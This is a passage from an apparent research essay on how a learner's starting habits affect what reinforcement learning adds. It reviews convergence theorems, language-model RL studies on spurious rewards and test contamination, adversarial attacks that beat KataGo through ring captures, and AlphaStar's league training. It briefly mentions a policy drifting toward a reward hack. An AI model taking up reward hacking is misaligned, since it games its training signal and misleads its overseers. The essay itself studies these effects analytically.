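Missing information also doesn't fully explain why people fail to switch to a better option. In the experiments of *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments* (2022), participants adapted more slowly when an option got better over time than when one got worse, even if they saw the outcomes of both options after every choice. With both outcomes shown, they picked the better option in the second period 52% of the time when an option had improved and 64% when one had worsened. When they saw only the outcome of their own choice, the figures were 44% and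 67%. The hot stove effect may account for this wider gap, but something else kept people from switching even with full information.

The practice example differs from the hot stove effect. In Denrell's account, an option has a fixed value that the learner misjudges, and more data would correct the error. In the practice example, the learner's early judgment is accurate, because the new method does fail 80% of the time at first. More data about those attempts would confirm the judgment, and only practice can change it.

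### Whether training ends in the same place anyway

The main objection to drawing premise 4 from these models comes from theorems about where training ends. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) proved that if each action has its own logit and training follows the exact gradient, the policy converges to the best-rewarded action from any starting point. The paper extended this to tasks with several steps, provided that training starts in every possible situation with some positive probability. The later paper by Mei and colleagues on bandits proved the same for updates based on sampled actions and noisy rewards. In that setting, an action's probability cannot shrink faster than in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is the number of updates. Because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no upper limit, the learner tries every action infinitely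 often. On this evidence, starting dispositions affect only the path training takes, not where it ends. The practice example and the reward hack also fit the objection, since both copies end up with the new method and the honest policy eventually drifts to the hack.

The theorems are correct, and they rule out one version of the strong reading. If one action is best and has its own logit, no starting disposition can prevent the model from eventually learning it. But the theorems still allow starting dispositions to have large effects on skill.

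When several actions share the highest reward, convergence guarantees only that the model will end up taking one or more of them. Amplification favours those the model was already more likely to take, so even unlimited training does not remove the influence of its initial tendencies. Which action it settles on doesn't affect the reward, but it can affect which skills the model learns. For example, if careful debugging and searching a project's history earn the same reward, a model that settles on debugging gets hardly any practice at the different skills that searching requires.

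The theorems also contain the starting point in their constants. In the 2020 paper, Mei and colleagues show that after *t* updates with a step size of 0.4, on a scale where rewards lie between 0 and 1, the shortfall from the best possible reward is at most

$$\frac{5}{c^2\,t}$$

where *c* is the lowest probability that the best action has had so far. To guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.1, the bound requires about 560 updates if *c* is 0.3, and 125,000 if it is 0.02. A bound of this kind can be pessimistic, but their simulations show that the dependence is real. With three actions that earn 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, they compared two starting policies that both put 94% on the worst action. One gave 5% to the best action and 1% to the second-best, and it was close to the optimum after 100 updates. The other swapped those two figures and took more than 7,000 updates to get away from the second-best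 action.

In the slow run, the second-best action starts out five times as likely as the best one and has nearly as large an advantage, so its logit rises more than four times as fast. Once the second-best action dominates, the best action's logit rises very slowly, because its advantage is only about 0.1 and is multiplied by a tiny probability. Mei and Osband (2026) call this self-trapping in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* and note that bad actions make it worse. As long as the model still sometimes takes bad actions, they pull the average reward below what the dominant action earns, which gives the dominant action a positive advantage. Its logit then keeps rising, because multiplying that advantage by a probability close to 1 barely reduces it.

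Learning from sampled actions does not shorten the wait. Mei and colleagues (2023) prove that in some problems, the policy makes almost no progress for a number of updates inversely proportional to the best action's starting probability, which is nearly the same relationship as in the practice example. In their simulations with ten actions, the best action's probability plateaued for a long time before rising when it started at 0.02 or 0.03. Subtracting the average reward so far usually helps, but here it made the plateaus worse. The learner mostly chose a mediocre action, so the average was close to that action's reward, and the best action looked only slightly better than average on the rare occasions it was tried.

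Learning can be far slower on tasks with many steps. In *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) construct tasks that require at least as many updates as the number of situations raised to a power, and that power grows exponentially with how far ahead rewards matter. This holds even with exact gradients and a benign starting policy. These worst cases show that a guarantee of eventual convergence may be worthless in practice, but they don't show that learning is this slow on ordinary tasks.

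The update rule is part of the problem. Mei and Osband propose a rule that weights each action's contribution according to its advantage multiplied by how unlikely it was, so rare successes count almost fully and rare failures count very little. Their rule escapes the same bad start of 1%, 5% and 94% much faster than the ordinary gradient does. For a limiting version that ignores actions with negative advantage, they prove that the time to escape grows only with the logarithm of the odds against the best action. The bound is also inversely proportional to the total probability of all actions other than the dominant one, so a habit that takes up 99.9% of attempts could still last a long time. Reweighting also can't help an action that is missing from the sample.

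Finally, the convergence theorems assume a separate logit for every action, whereas in a neural network all actions depend on the same weights. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Mei and colleagues, 2025) studies a simple case of shared parameters, in which two adjustable numbers determine the logits of three or four actions. In one example the actions earn 9, 8, 7 and 6. From some starting points, following the exact gradient leads the policy to settle on the action worth 8, because every small change to the two numbers makes the policy worse. If the same features are attached to the actions in a different order, the policy reaches the action worth 9 from any starting point. In another example, training can fail even though the two numbers can represent the rewards perfectly. In such cases the starting policy determines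 the final one even with a single best action, exact gradients and unlimited time. Mei and Osband also give a counterexample for their own rule when situations share parameters. In a test on images of handwritten digits, however, a small network using the rule still recovered from bad starts faster than one using the ordinary gradient.

It is hard to say how common such traps are in large networks. A model with two adjustable numbers can change in few ways, but a network with billions of weights may nearly always have some change available that improves the reward. Because methods can share weights, practice at one may also improve a related method that the model neglects. Geodesic describe their simulations as sources of intuition, not as proof that language models behave the same way.

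These models support the weak reading of premise 4, since the starting disposition strongly affects how soon a skill appears, by a factor of 15 in the practice example and about 70 in the 2020 simulations. With unlimited training, the strong reading holds only for ties and for some models with shared parameters. The practical version of the strong reading, that a skill will not appear within a developer's training budget, holds whenever that budget falls between the times the two starting points require. For example, the two coding models have different skills after 500 updates but not after 3,000.

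## Evidence that a language model's starting habits affect what training adds

The mathematical models do not establish whether premise 4 holds in language models. In several experiments from 2025 and 2026, different language models went through the same reinforcement learning (RL), and some improved far more than others.

Nearly every such result has two possible explanations. The successful model may already have had a habit of using a method that training could strengthen, or it may already have had the necessary knowledge, such as relevant facts, memorized answers or how to carry out the method. For example, a coding model that quickly gets better at date bugs may have started out reproducing failures more often than other models, or it may have already learned the leap-year rules. Premise 4 is about dispositions, so only the first explanation supports it.

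### Four habits in a number game

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy et al., 2025) compared two language models with about 3 billion weights each, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. Both were trained on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player adds, subtracts, multiplies and divides given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Each model had 250 steps of RL, with four attempts at each puzzle. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and the right format earned a bonus of 0.1.

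The two models started with similarly low scores. Around step 30, Qwen began to write longer and more accurate answers, and it finished at about 60%. Llama finished at about 30%. Gandhi and colleagues attribute the gap to four habits:

- Verification: checking an intermediate result.
- Backtracking: dropping an approach that isn't working and trying another.
- Subgoal setting: breaking the problem into smaller steps.
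- Backward chaining: working back from the target to the given numbers.

Another language model counted these habits in the answers. Before RL, Qwen used all four more than Llama did. During RL, Qwen verified and backtracked more as its scores rose, while Llama did little of either throughout.

This comparison can't rule out differences in knowledge as the cause, since the two companies trained their models on different text. So Gandhi and colleagues changed Llama's habits before RL. They had a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write Countdown puzzle solutions that displayed chosen habits, trained Llama to imitate 1,000 of them, and then ran the same RL as before. In another experiment, they used mathematical web pages instead of Countdown solutions.

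| What Llama imitated before RL | Result after RL |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | about 30% |
| Countdown solutions with the habits | as good as Qwen or better |
| The same, but only solutions with wrong answers | same as the row above |
| Empty reasoning, or filler of the same length | about 30–35% |
| Mathematical text rich in the habits | about as good as Qwen |
| Mathematical text with few of the habits | limited improvement |

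The wrong answers help separate the effect of habit from that of knowledge. A correct worked solution teaches a model both how to approach a puzzle and which combination of numbers solves it. A solution that ends in a wrong answer can still demonstrate backtracking, but imitating it can't teach the model a combination that works. If Llama had mainly lacked knowledge of correct solutions, the wrong ones should have helped it less, but they helped just as much. The filler text rules out the explanation that Llama only needed practice at writing longer answers.

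But even a failed attempt at Countdown may contain mostly correct sums, and it shows how to notice that a total is too high and choose what to try next. Llama may therefore have learned how to backtrack as well as the tendency to do it, and only the tendency is a disposition. So although the experiment separates the habit from knowledge of the answers, it doesn't separate it from knowledge of the method.

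When Gandhi and colleagues trained Qwen to imitate a thousand solutions with empty reasoning, it stopped exploring the four habits during RL, and its performance suffered. So few examples are unlikely to have erased much of what Qwen knew about arithmetic. They more likely changed what it was inclined to write.

Llama's first set of examples came from Countdown, the game it was about to play, so the habits might have been specific to that game. To test this, Gandhi and colleagues took pages from OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, and sorted them by whether they displayed the habits. A language model then rewrote both groups in the same question-and-answer format, giving 8.3 million tokens of each. Habits from general mathematical text carried over to Countdown, which makes them look more like dispositions in the strict sense.

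When Llama started with all four habits, RL made it backtrack and verify more but set fewer subgoals and do less backward chaining. Yet either of the declining habits persisted if Llama had learned only that habit and backtracking. The bandit models predict something similar, because a method's advantage depends on what else the model does. But all these results come from two small models and one game, and Gandhi and colleagues expect different tasks to favour different habits.

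### Models that improved under random rewards

If training mostly strengthens habits a model already has, even an uninformative reward might improve its performance. Shao, Li and colleagues tested this in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) using Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model Alibaba had specialised in mathematics. The model initially scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems. They then trained copies of it for 300 steps with GRPO, changing only the rule for which attempts earned a reward.

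| Attempts that earned the reward | Change in MATH-500 score (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Those with the correct answer | +29.1 |
| Those matching the model's most common answer | +27.1 |
| Those matching a particular wrong answer | +24.1 |
| A random half | +21.4 |
| Those with an answer in a box, right or wrong | +13.8 |

Rewarding attempts at random produced nearly three-quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers. Models from other families, including Llama and the open-source OLMo, usually did not improve or got worse under the random and wrong-answer rewards. A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so the difference must have come from something already in the models before this training.

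Shao and colleagues' main candidate is a habit they call code reasoning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 65% of the problems by writing a Python program and predicting its output, although it had no way to run the program. It was right 60.9% of the time when it did this and 28% of the time when it didn't. (One table in the paper gives 35% for the second figure, but only 28% fits the overall score.) The score therefore splits into habit and success rate in the same way as the date-bug example:

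$$0.494 \approx 0.65 \cdot 0.609 + 0.35 \cdot 0.28$$

Under random rewards, the share of answers with code eventually rose to 95.6%. If the success rates with and without code had stayed the same, this shift alone would have raised the score to about 59%, accounting for roughly half the actual gain. The calculation is crude, because the problems where the model switched to code may have been easier or harder than the rest, but it suggests that a change of habit could explain a large part of the improvement.

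Shao and colleagues found support for this when they forced models to begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python." Without any training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%, close to the 61% that the formula gives for a model that always uses code. The same opening cut Llama3.2-3B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 8.2%, so the habit of writing code helps only if the model is good at it.

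Random rewards can strengthen a habit, which Shao and colleagues attribute to clipping, the part of GRPO that limits how far one batch can move the policy. Random rewards push each token's probability up as often as down, so without clipping the pushes should cancel. If the limit is 20% in either direction, a token whose probability has fallen by more than 20% can only be pushed back up, and one whose probability has risen by more than 20% can only be pushed back down. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, illustrate the result with a token that has a probability of 0.85. It can never rise by 20%, because that would take it to 1.02, so clipping only blocks pushes down. A token with a probability of 0.5 can cross both limits, so it gets little net benefit.

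This would be a purer version of the loop in premise 3, since likely behaviour would become more likely without having worked better. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards no longer reliably improved performance, though it still rose or fell by chance in single runs. The abstract of *Spurious Rewards*, as revised in February 2026, presents clipping as the explanation. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) disagree in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They derive bounds on the bias and conclude that it is too weak to teach the model anything directly. They argue that clipping makes the model's output more predictable, which only sometimes helps.

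Correct rewards eventually weakened the habit of using code. After 150 steps, a copy trained on them used code for 237 of the 500 problems, down from 325 at the start, and scored 78.2%. Its code use rose at first, then fell as it got better at solving problems in ordinary language. A copy trained to put its answers in a box used code for 466 problems and scored 71.4%. This favours the weak reading of premise 4, that early habits fade with enough training, at least when the reward is informative and the model still uses the alternative often enough to improve at it.

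### Whether the model had seen the test

The rival explanation is that Qwen's pretraining data included the test questions. Wu and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 question and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the question word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%, even though the excerpt often left out what the question asked. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, Qwen's figures dropped to 0% and 2%.

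They then generated 5- and 10-step arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised, and repeated the RL. Qwen improved steadily with correct rewards. Random rewards made its training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewarding the worst answers quickly ruined its performance. Similarly, Shao and colleagues found that rewards other than the correct one changed scores by −0.4 to +4.5 points on a competition held after the models' training cutoff, while random and wrong-answer rewards raised scores by about 10 points on the previous year's competition.

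A third possibility is that the original score understated the model's ability. The model is very sensitive to its prompt, and Wu and colleagues found that the official chat format substantially lowered its accuracy. Much of the apparent gain from RL only restored the accuracy the model already had without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that to support a claim of improved reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the score the original model gets when its prompt includes a few worked examples.

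Memory explains much of the result on MATH-500, but the habit is still relevant. Qwen's continuations of the half-finished questions sometimes included Python code, so writing code may partly have been a way to retrieve a solution the model had seen. However, Shao and colleagues report that the model stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which a stored answer could not explain. It stopped using code when they reworded the problems. The arithmetic test is also limited, because strengthening a habit would improve the scores only if that habit works well on long sums.

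Later work has not settled whether contamination explains the gains from random rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* reports such gains in Llama and QwQ, which is unexpected given either Shao's or Wu's findings, and concludes that contamination can't fully explain them. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) favors memory as the explanation and locates layers that seem to switch the network from reasoning to recall. However, it counts questions as leaked if the model got them wrong before RL and right afterwards, which partly assumes that memory explains the gains.

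On either account, the starting model largely determined the effect of random rewards. But the experiment is weak evidence that habits affect which skills a model acquires, because the model probably did not acquire any new skills. According to a summary of *Spurious Rewards* for general readers, such training can raise scores "without teaching the model new reasoning skills".

### Whether RL adds skills at all

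This doubt also applies to RL with correct rewards. If RL only makes a model's existing skills more reliable, then the model's dispositions during RL can affect which skills it uses, but not which ones it has.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) make the best-known case for this view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after RL with verifiable rewards on mathematics, programming and questions about images, using several model families with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They measured pass@*k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts, for a wide range of *k*. The models did better on a single attempt after RL, but the original models caught up and then overtook them as *k* rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter model given 128 attempts at each problem solved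 about 9% more problems before RL than after.

An invented example with two problems shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a model solves the first problem in 30% of attempts and the second in 2%, and RL changes these rates to 90% and zero. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%. With 256 attempts per problem, however, the original model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model can solve only the first. RL often makes a model's attempts less varied, which can easily eliminate rare successes.

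Success in one of several hundred attempts might be luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind answers to the hardest problems that the models solved. In one set of 25 such problems, the original model gave at least one valid argument for 24. The RL-trained model also solved 25, with a valid argument for 23. They used pass@k again to compare the models on programming, where a lucky guess is unlikely to pass every test. They also report that the original model already assigned reasonable probability to the arguments the trained model wrote, whereas training a model to imitate a stronger one could add new arguments.

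Part of this dispute is about what counts as a skill. Yue and colleagues treat a problem as within a model's reach if one attempt in several hundred succeeds. If skill instead means how often a model succeeds when it uses a method, going from 2% to 60% is a large gain in skill, even though pass@256 barely changes. Pass@k can't show whether a model carries out a method better or uses it more often, because either change raises the overall success rate.

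Yue and colleagues' result suggests that the starting model sets a ceiling on what RL can reach, but it doesn't show whether the model's habits or its knowledge set that ceiling. They present the ceiling as a limit of the RL methods of the time, not of RL in general, and suggest that longer training and better exploration might overcome it.

*ProRL* (2025), short for prolonged reinforcement learning, argues that longer training does expand what a model can solve. This could happen because longer training gives the model more chances to succeed at hard problems. If a model solves a problem once in 256 attempts, about 94% of groups of 16 attempts contain no success, so the model learns nothing from them. If training returns to the problem 15 times, the chance of at least one success is 61%, and with 150 returns a success is almost certain. Practice on easier problems may also improve the odds.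 If long runs generally bring such problems within reach, the starting point matters less for where a model ends up, consistent with the weak reading.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to give the model a first success instead of waiting for one. Using 256 attempts per problem, they found 10 problems that the model rarely solved and 10 that it just failed to solve. They trained it on a teacher's solutions to these 20 problems, then ran ordinary GRPO on problems in a suitable range of difficulty. They ran this cycle three times. Across five starting models and three mathematics tests, the method raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while RL alone lowered it by 0.5.

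The second figure is consistent with Yue and colleagues' findings, and the first shows that a small change in the starting point can greatly change what RL adds. About 60 worked solutions can't contain much of the knowledge needed for hundreds of other problems, but the teacher's instructions called for self-reflection and several approaches to each problem, which resemble the habits Gandhi and colleagues described. Habits are therefore a plausible explanation, though the solutions also taught methods, and Cai and colleagues changed which training problems they used at the same time.

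### Starting RL earlier

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) varied the starting point for reinforcement learning (RL) by applying GRPO, an RL method, to copies of a model saved at different stages of pretraining. The model had 1 billion weights and was trained on 50 billion tokens of text. After RL, a copy saved after only 4 billion tokens improved from about 2% to about 18% on GSM8K, a test of school-level math word problems. Its pass@32, the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts, also rose substantially, so RL did more than make a few existing solutions more reliable.

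Bansal and colleagues also trained the same saved copies in the usual order, first to imitate worked solutions and then with RL. Imitation raised pass@32, and the RL that followed lowered it slightly. They conclude that RL narrows a model's range only after imitation. They suggest that a model refines the solutions it has already seen to the training questions, but has to discover its own if it hasn't seen any.

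Nevertheless, for copies trained on at least 10 billion tokens, RL alone and imitation followed by RL ended with about the same pass@1 and pass@32. RL's effect on pass@32 differed between the two routes partly because of how much imitation had already achieved. On this test, the starting point affected RL's contribution more than it affected the final result, which again fits the weak reading.

Their conclusion about imitation is also hard to reconcile with the results of Yue and colleagues, who applied RL directly to pretrained models in their mathematics experiments and still saw the original models overtake the RL-trained ones as the number of attempts grew. One possible reason is that Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32 attempts, while some of the original models overtook only after hundreds. Another is that Yue and colleagues used models that had finished pretraining, which may have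 included many worked solutions, as Wu and colleagues' results suggest for Qwen.

Chance strongly affected the results for the earliest copies, saved between 4 and 10 billion tokens of pretraining. Some runs improved a lot and others barely at all, although they differed only in their random seed. *RL Excursions during Pretraining* (Bansal, Mohri, Qin and colleagues, 2026), an earlier write-up, explains that the results for these copies come from the best of four runs, so they show what RL can do rather than its usual effect. Good and bad runs earned similar rewards in training. Runs from one saved copy start with the same dispositions and knowledge, so neither can explain the difference. Geodesic's simulations showed how luck in the first few groups can produce such a split.

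On harder competition problems, RL alone helped less and didn't catch up with the usual order of training. Adding 10 billion tokens of math-heavy text to pretraining made RL considerably more effective. Making the model four times larger raised its scores before and after RL, but not the gain from RL. The gain from RL therefore depended more on the pretraining text than on the model's size. Such text supplies both knowledge and habits, and the only hint about which matters comes from Gandhi and colleagues' comparison, in which mathematical text with few of the four habits did little for Llama.

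### Separating habit from knowledge

These studies mostly measure something narrower than a disposition that holds across situations. Whether Qwen reasoned in code depended on how the question was worded. The habits Llama learned from web pages are the best candidates for such a disposition, because they appeared in a task the pages didn't cover. But nothing shows that Llama preferred to backtrack or had a motive for doing so.

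A cleaner experiment would start with two copies of one model that are equally good at a method but differ in how often they use it. For careful debugging, a researcher could first teach both copies the method until it works about 20% of the time, which leaves room to improve. The researcher would then change only how often each copy chooses the method, by training the copies on only the opening line of an answer, such as "First I'll reproduce the failure" or "I'll try changing this line". One copy might end up debugging carefully in 30% of its attempts and the other in 2%, the same figures as in the practice example.

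Training on opening lines could still affect skill, because both depend on the same weights. To check, the researcher would force both copies to begin with the careful opening, as Shao and colleagues did with Python, and compare their success rates. With 2,000 forced attempts from each copy, a gap of more than about 3 percentage points would be unlikely to arise by chance. The bugs would be newly written so that neither copy could have memorized the answers. Both copies would also need to do equally well on questions about dates and calendars, and when forced to use the guessing method.

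The researcher would then train both copies with the same RL, without forced openings, and repeat the experiment with many random seeds. At several points during training, the researcher would measure each copy's success rate on forced attempts, because overall pass rates combine habit and skill. If the copies improved equally on forced attempts, their habits would have affected only which skill they used. If the copy that started at 30% improved more, the difference could not come from prior knowledge, and continuing both runs well past the usual training length would show whether the other copy catches up.

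A second pair of copies would measure the effect of knowledge in the same way. Both would use careful debugging equally often, but one would have read much more about dates and calendars. Comparing the gaps in the two pairs would show how much each factor contributes. Another run would test the mechanism by forcing the 2% copy to open with careful debugging in 30% of its training attempts. If it then learned as fast as the first copy, the amount of practice would explain the gap. If it still lagged, the training on opening lines probably changed something besides the habit.

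## Self-play, where a model's own style sets its lessons

In every experiment so far, someone other than the model chose the tasks, so the model's habits affected how it attempted a date bug or a number puzzle but not which ones it was given. In self-play, the model or copies of it supply the opponents, partners or tasks, so its dispositions also affect what it can learn from.

Self-play is older than language models. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) recounts that IBM researchers used it in 1992 for TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that learned by playing versions of itself. DeepMind's AlphaZero later used it to become superhuman at Go, chess and shogi. Self-play is appealing partly because the learner always faces an opponent of its own strength. It keeps winning some games and losing others, and it learns from the difference in reward.

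### One cycle of training

KataGo, a free Go program, learns in this way. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. These empty points are the group's liberties. KataGo's network looks at a position and produces a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. One training cycle has four steps:

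1. The current network plays both sides of many games. Before each move, a search program looks ahead, using the network to suggest moves for both players and to judge the positions they lead to.
2. The program records the positions, the moves that the search favoured and the winner of each game.
3. Training shifts the network's move probabilities towards the search's choices, and its win estimates towards the actual results.
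4. The updated network replaces the old one and plays itself.

This differs from the plain policy gradient because the search can favour a move the network considered unlikely. But the search mostly explores moves the network already rates highly, and it assumes the opponent would reply as the network would. If the network overlooks a threat when defending, it will probably also fail to make that threat when attacking, so its games contain few examples that could correct the mistake.

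Self-play makes learning depend more on a model's habits. Suppose a certain kind of fight happens only if one player offers it and the other accepts. One learner offers it in 10% of games and another in 1%. Against outside opponents who accept half the time, they get the fight in 5% and 0.5% of games, a tenfold difference. If each plays itself instead, and accepts as rarely as it offers, they get it in 1% and 0.01% of games, a hundredfold difference, because each learner's offer rate is squared.

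### A threat that KataGo's games rarely raised

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for threats that self-play had missed. They trained a second network, the adversary, solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary started from random weights and could query KataGo's network to predict its replies. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo, then stronger ones as it began to win.

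The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. This worked only when KataGo used little or no search, and a hand-written rule about passing stopped it. Wang and colleagues then trained a second adversary against the patched program. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring.

This cyclic attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games against an unpatched KataGo that searched 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Even at 10 million positions per move, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games. It typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often fell only one move before it lost the ring. Amateurs can beat the adversary, which was trained with about 14% as much computing power as KataGo. One of the researchers,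 a Go expert, learned the attack from the game records and used it to win more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

David Wu, KataGo's developer, proposed an explanation in the comments on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. The network may count a group's liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone. This works on a branching chain, but on a ring the totals can go round, so the network counts the same liberties again. Wu estimated that vulnerable large rings arise in fewer than 0.1% of games. Training therefore put little pressure on the network to replace a method that usually works.

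KataGo's own style probably wasn't the main reason these rings were rare. Wu added that a notable case comes up only every few years in top professional play, so a program with different habits might not have met many more. Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, two strong programs from separate training runs, have the same weakness. The adversary won 6.1% and 3.5% of its games against them, respectively, without having trained against either. The Go results support premise 1, that a learner learns from what it tries, better than premise 4. The programs lacked a skill that their games seldom required, and they seem to have lacked it despite different starting points.

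### What the later defences achieved

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the cyclic attack was already under way, and they later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 50 games against a new KataGo network that searched 32 positions per move. But Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against an updated KataGo that searched 4,096 positions per move, still by capturing rings of stones.

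Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they replaced the convolutional network, which passes information between neighbouring points, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They then trained new attackers against each defence.

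| Defence | New attack | Positions searched per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games started from ring positions (December 2023) | gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Games started from ring positions (May 2024) | cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | cyclic, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | cyclic, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
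| Vision transformer | cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. For example, the separately trained attacker in the fourth row won only 4% of games when the defender searched 4,096 positions per move. Each defender also learned to beat the attackers it had already faced, but this skill did not carry over well to rings of a slightly different shape, which people find easy to handle.

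The transformer result suggests that Wu's account cannot depend entirely on convolutional networks. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause, because playing only against an identical opponent may discourage exploration. However, KataGo played many games against cyclic attackers during the nine-round defence and still did not learn a general defence. A lack of examples is therefore a better explanation for why the weakness arose than for why it lasted.

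KataGo's developers have continued to add positions that it misjudges. Nate Morse, a Go teacher whom Lantz interviewed in *Go Lives* in 2026, says the obvious form of the attack no longer works. He expects that KataGo has many other weaknesses but that most are harder for people to understand.

### AlphaStar's league

In StarCraft II, players build up an economy and an army and fight in real time. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* describes an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it tries air units, it will use them badly and do worse. Any method that needs practice has this problem, but here the method consists of thousands of coordinated actions.

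Self-play adds to the problem. DeepMind explains that some strategies are easier to improve than others, so ordinary reinforcement learning concentrates on the easier ones. The others then look less and less effective because the agent has stopped practicing them. Agents can also forget what they learned and cycle through the same strategies. If one version mostly plays the equivalent of rock, the next learns paper, the next scissors, and a later one returns to rock without overall progress.

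To keep strategies from disappearing, DeepMind first trained AlphaStar to imitate 971,000 games by human players. During the reinforcement learning that followed, a penalty discouraged it from drifting away from human play, and some agents earned extra reward for following a strategy taken from a randomly chosen human game. It also trained in a league with three kinds of agent:

- Main agents tried to beat everyone, including old versions of themselves.
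- Main exploiters played against the main agents and looked for their weaknesses.
- League exploiters looked for weaknesses shared by the whole league.

DeepMind periodically reset the exploiters to the network that had only imitated people, so they did not keep building on the habits of one long run. Main agents spent 35% of their games on ordinary self-play and most of the rest on past players, with a preference for those they found difficult. If *x* is the agent's chance of beating an old player, the weight on that player is

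$$f(x) = (1-x)^p$$

where a larger *p* concentrates training on the hardest opponents. With *p* = 2, an agent that beats three old players 90%, 50% and 10% of the time would play them in about 1%, 23% and 76% of these games. Under an even mixture, a rare strategy that defeats the agent would make up only a small part of its training, and the agent could largely ignore it.

After 44 days, the league had produced nearly 900 players, and AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of human players. In a smaller experiment with one map and one match-up, Vinyals and colleagues compared ways of using the human games. The ratings are on the Elo scale, with zero set as the rating of a program that does nothing.

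| Training | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human games | 149 |
| Imitation of human games only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for drifting from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following human strategies as well | 1,540 |

The last three rows are more informative than the gap between the first and last, which could reflect either habit or knowledge, since human games supply both. The agents in those three rows all began reinforcement learning with the same imitation training, and so with the same knowledge of human play. Reinforcement learning alone added 84 points to the imitation score, but it added 464 when the penalty kept the agent close to human play, and 604 with the extra rewards. So what the agents kept trying seems to have mattered a great deal.

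The experiment still doesn't isolate the effect of disposition, because the penalty may also have kept the agents from forgetting how to carry out human strategies, and the extra rewards changed the training objective. It was also short, so the weaker agents might have caught up later. Adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' rating further, from 1,540 to 1,824, which suggests that the choice of opponents affects skill even when the agents keep their human starting point.

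### Agents with social preferences

Other researchers have varied agents' dispositions directly. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018), Hughes, Leibo and colleagues trained groups of five agents in two apple-collecting games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the field to clear waste from the water supply. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and a patch that agents strip bare never recovers. Agents in both games can also fine each other.

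Ordinary agents did badly as a group in both games. Hughes and colleagues then added a dislike of inequality, borrowed from behavioural economics. If agent *i* earns *r*ᵢ in a group of *N*, its adjusted reward is

$$U_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r_j-r_i,0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r_i-r_j,0)$$

The α term penalises an agent for having less than others, which resembles envy, and the β term penalises it for having more, which resembles guilt. Suppose one agent collects 6 apples and the other four collect 2 each. With α = 5 and β = 0.05, the values that gave the strongest results, the first agent's reward falls from 6 to 5.8, while each of the other agents' rewards falls from 2 to −3. The version for the apple games uses running totals that fade over time, because agents rarely collect apples at the same moment.

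The two aversions helped with different skills. In Cleanup, agents with guilt cleared more waste and the group collected more apples, whereas envy did not help. In Harvest, guilt helped a little and envy helped much more, because envious agents fined those who took too much. Both aversions penalize overuse immediately, so the agents do not have to connect it with a shortage much later.

Because these preferences were part of the reward, the averse agents had a different goal as well as a different inclination, so their improvement is not evidence that dispositions affect skill when the reward stays the same. Their effect on their partners is more relevant. In Harvest, one envious agent in a group of five was enough to improve the group's results. The other four agents' rewards did not include this preference, but they were learning alongside an agent that punished overharvesting.

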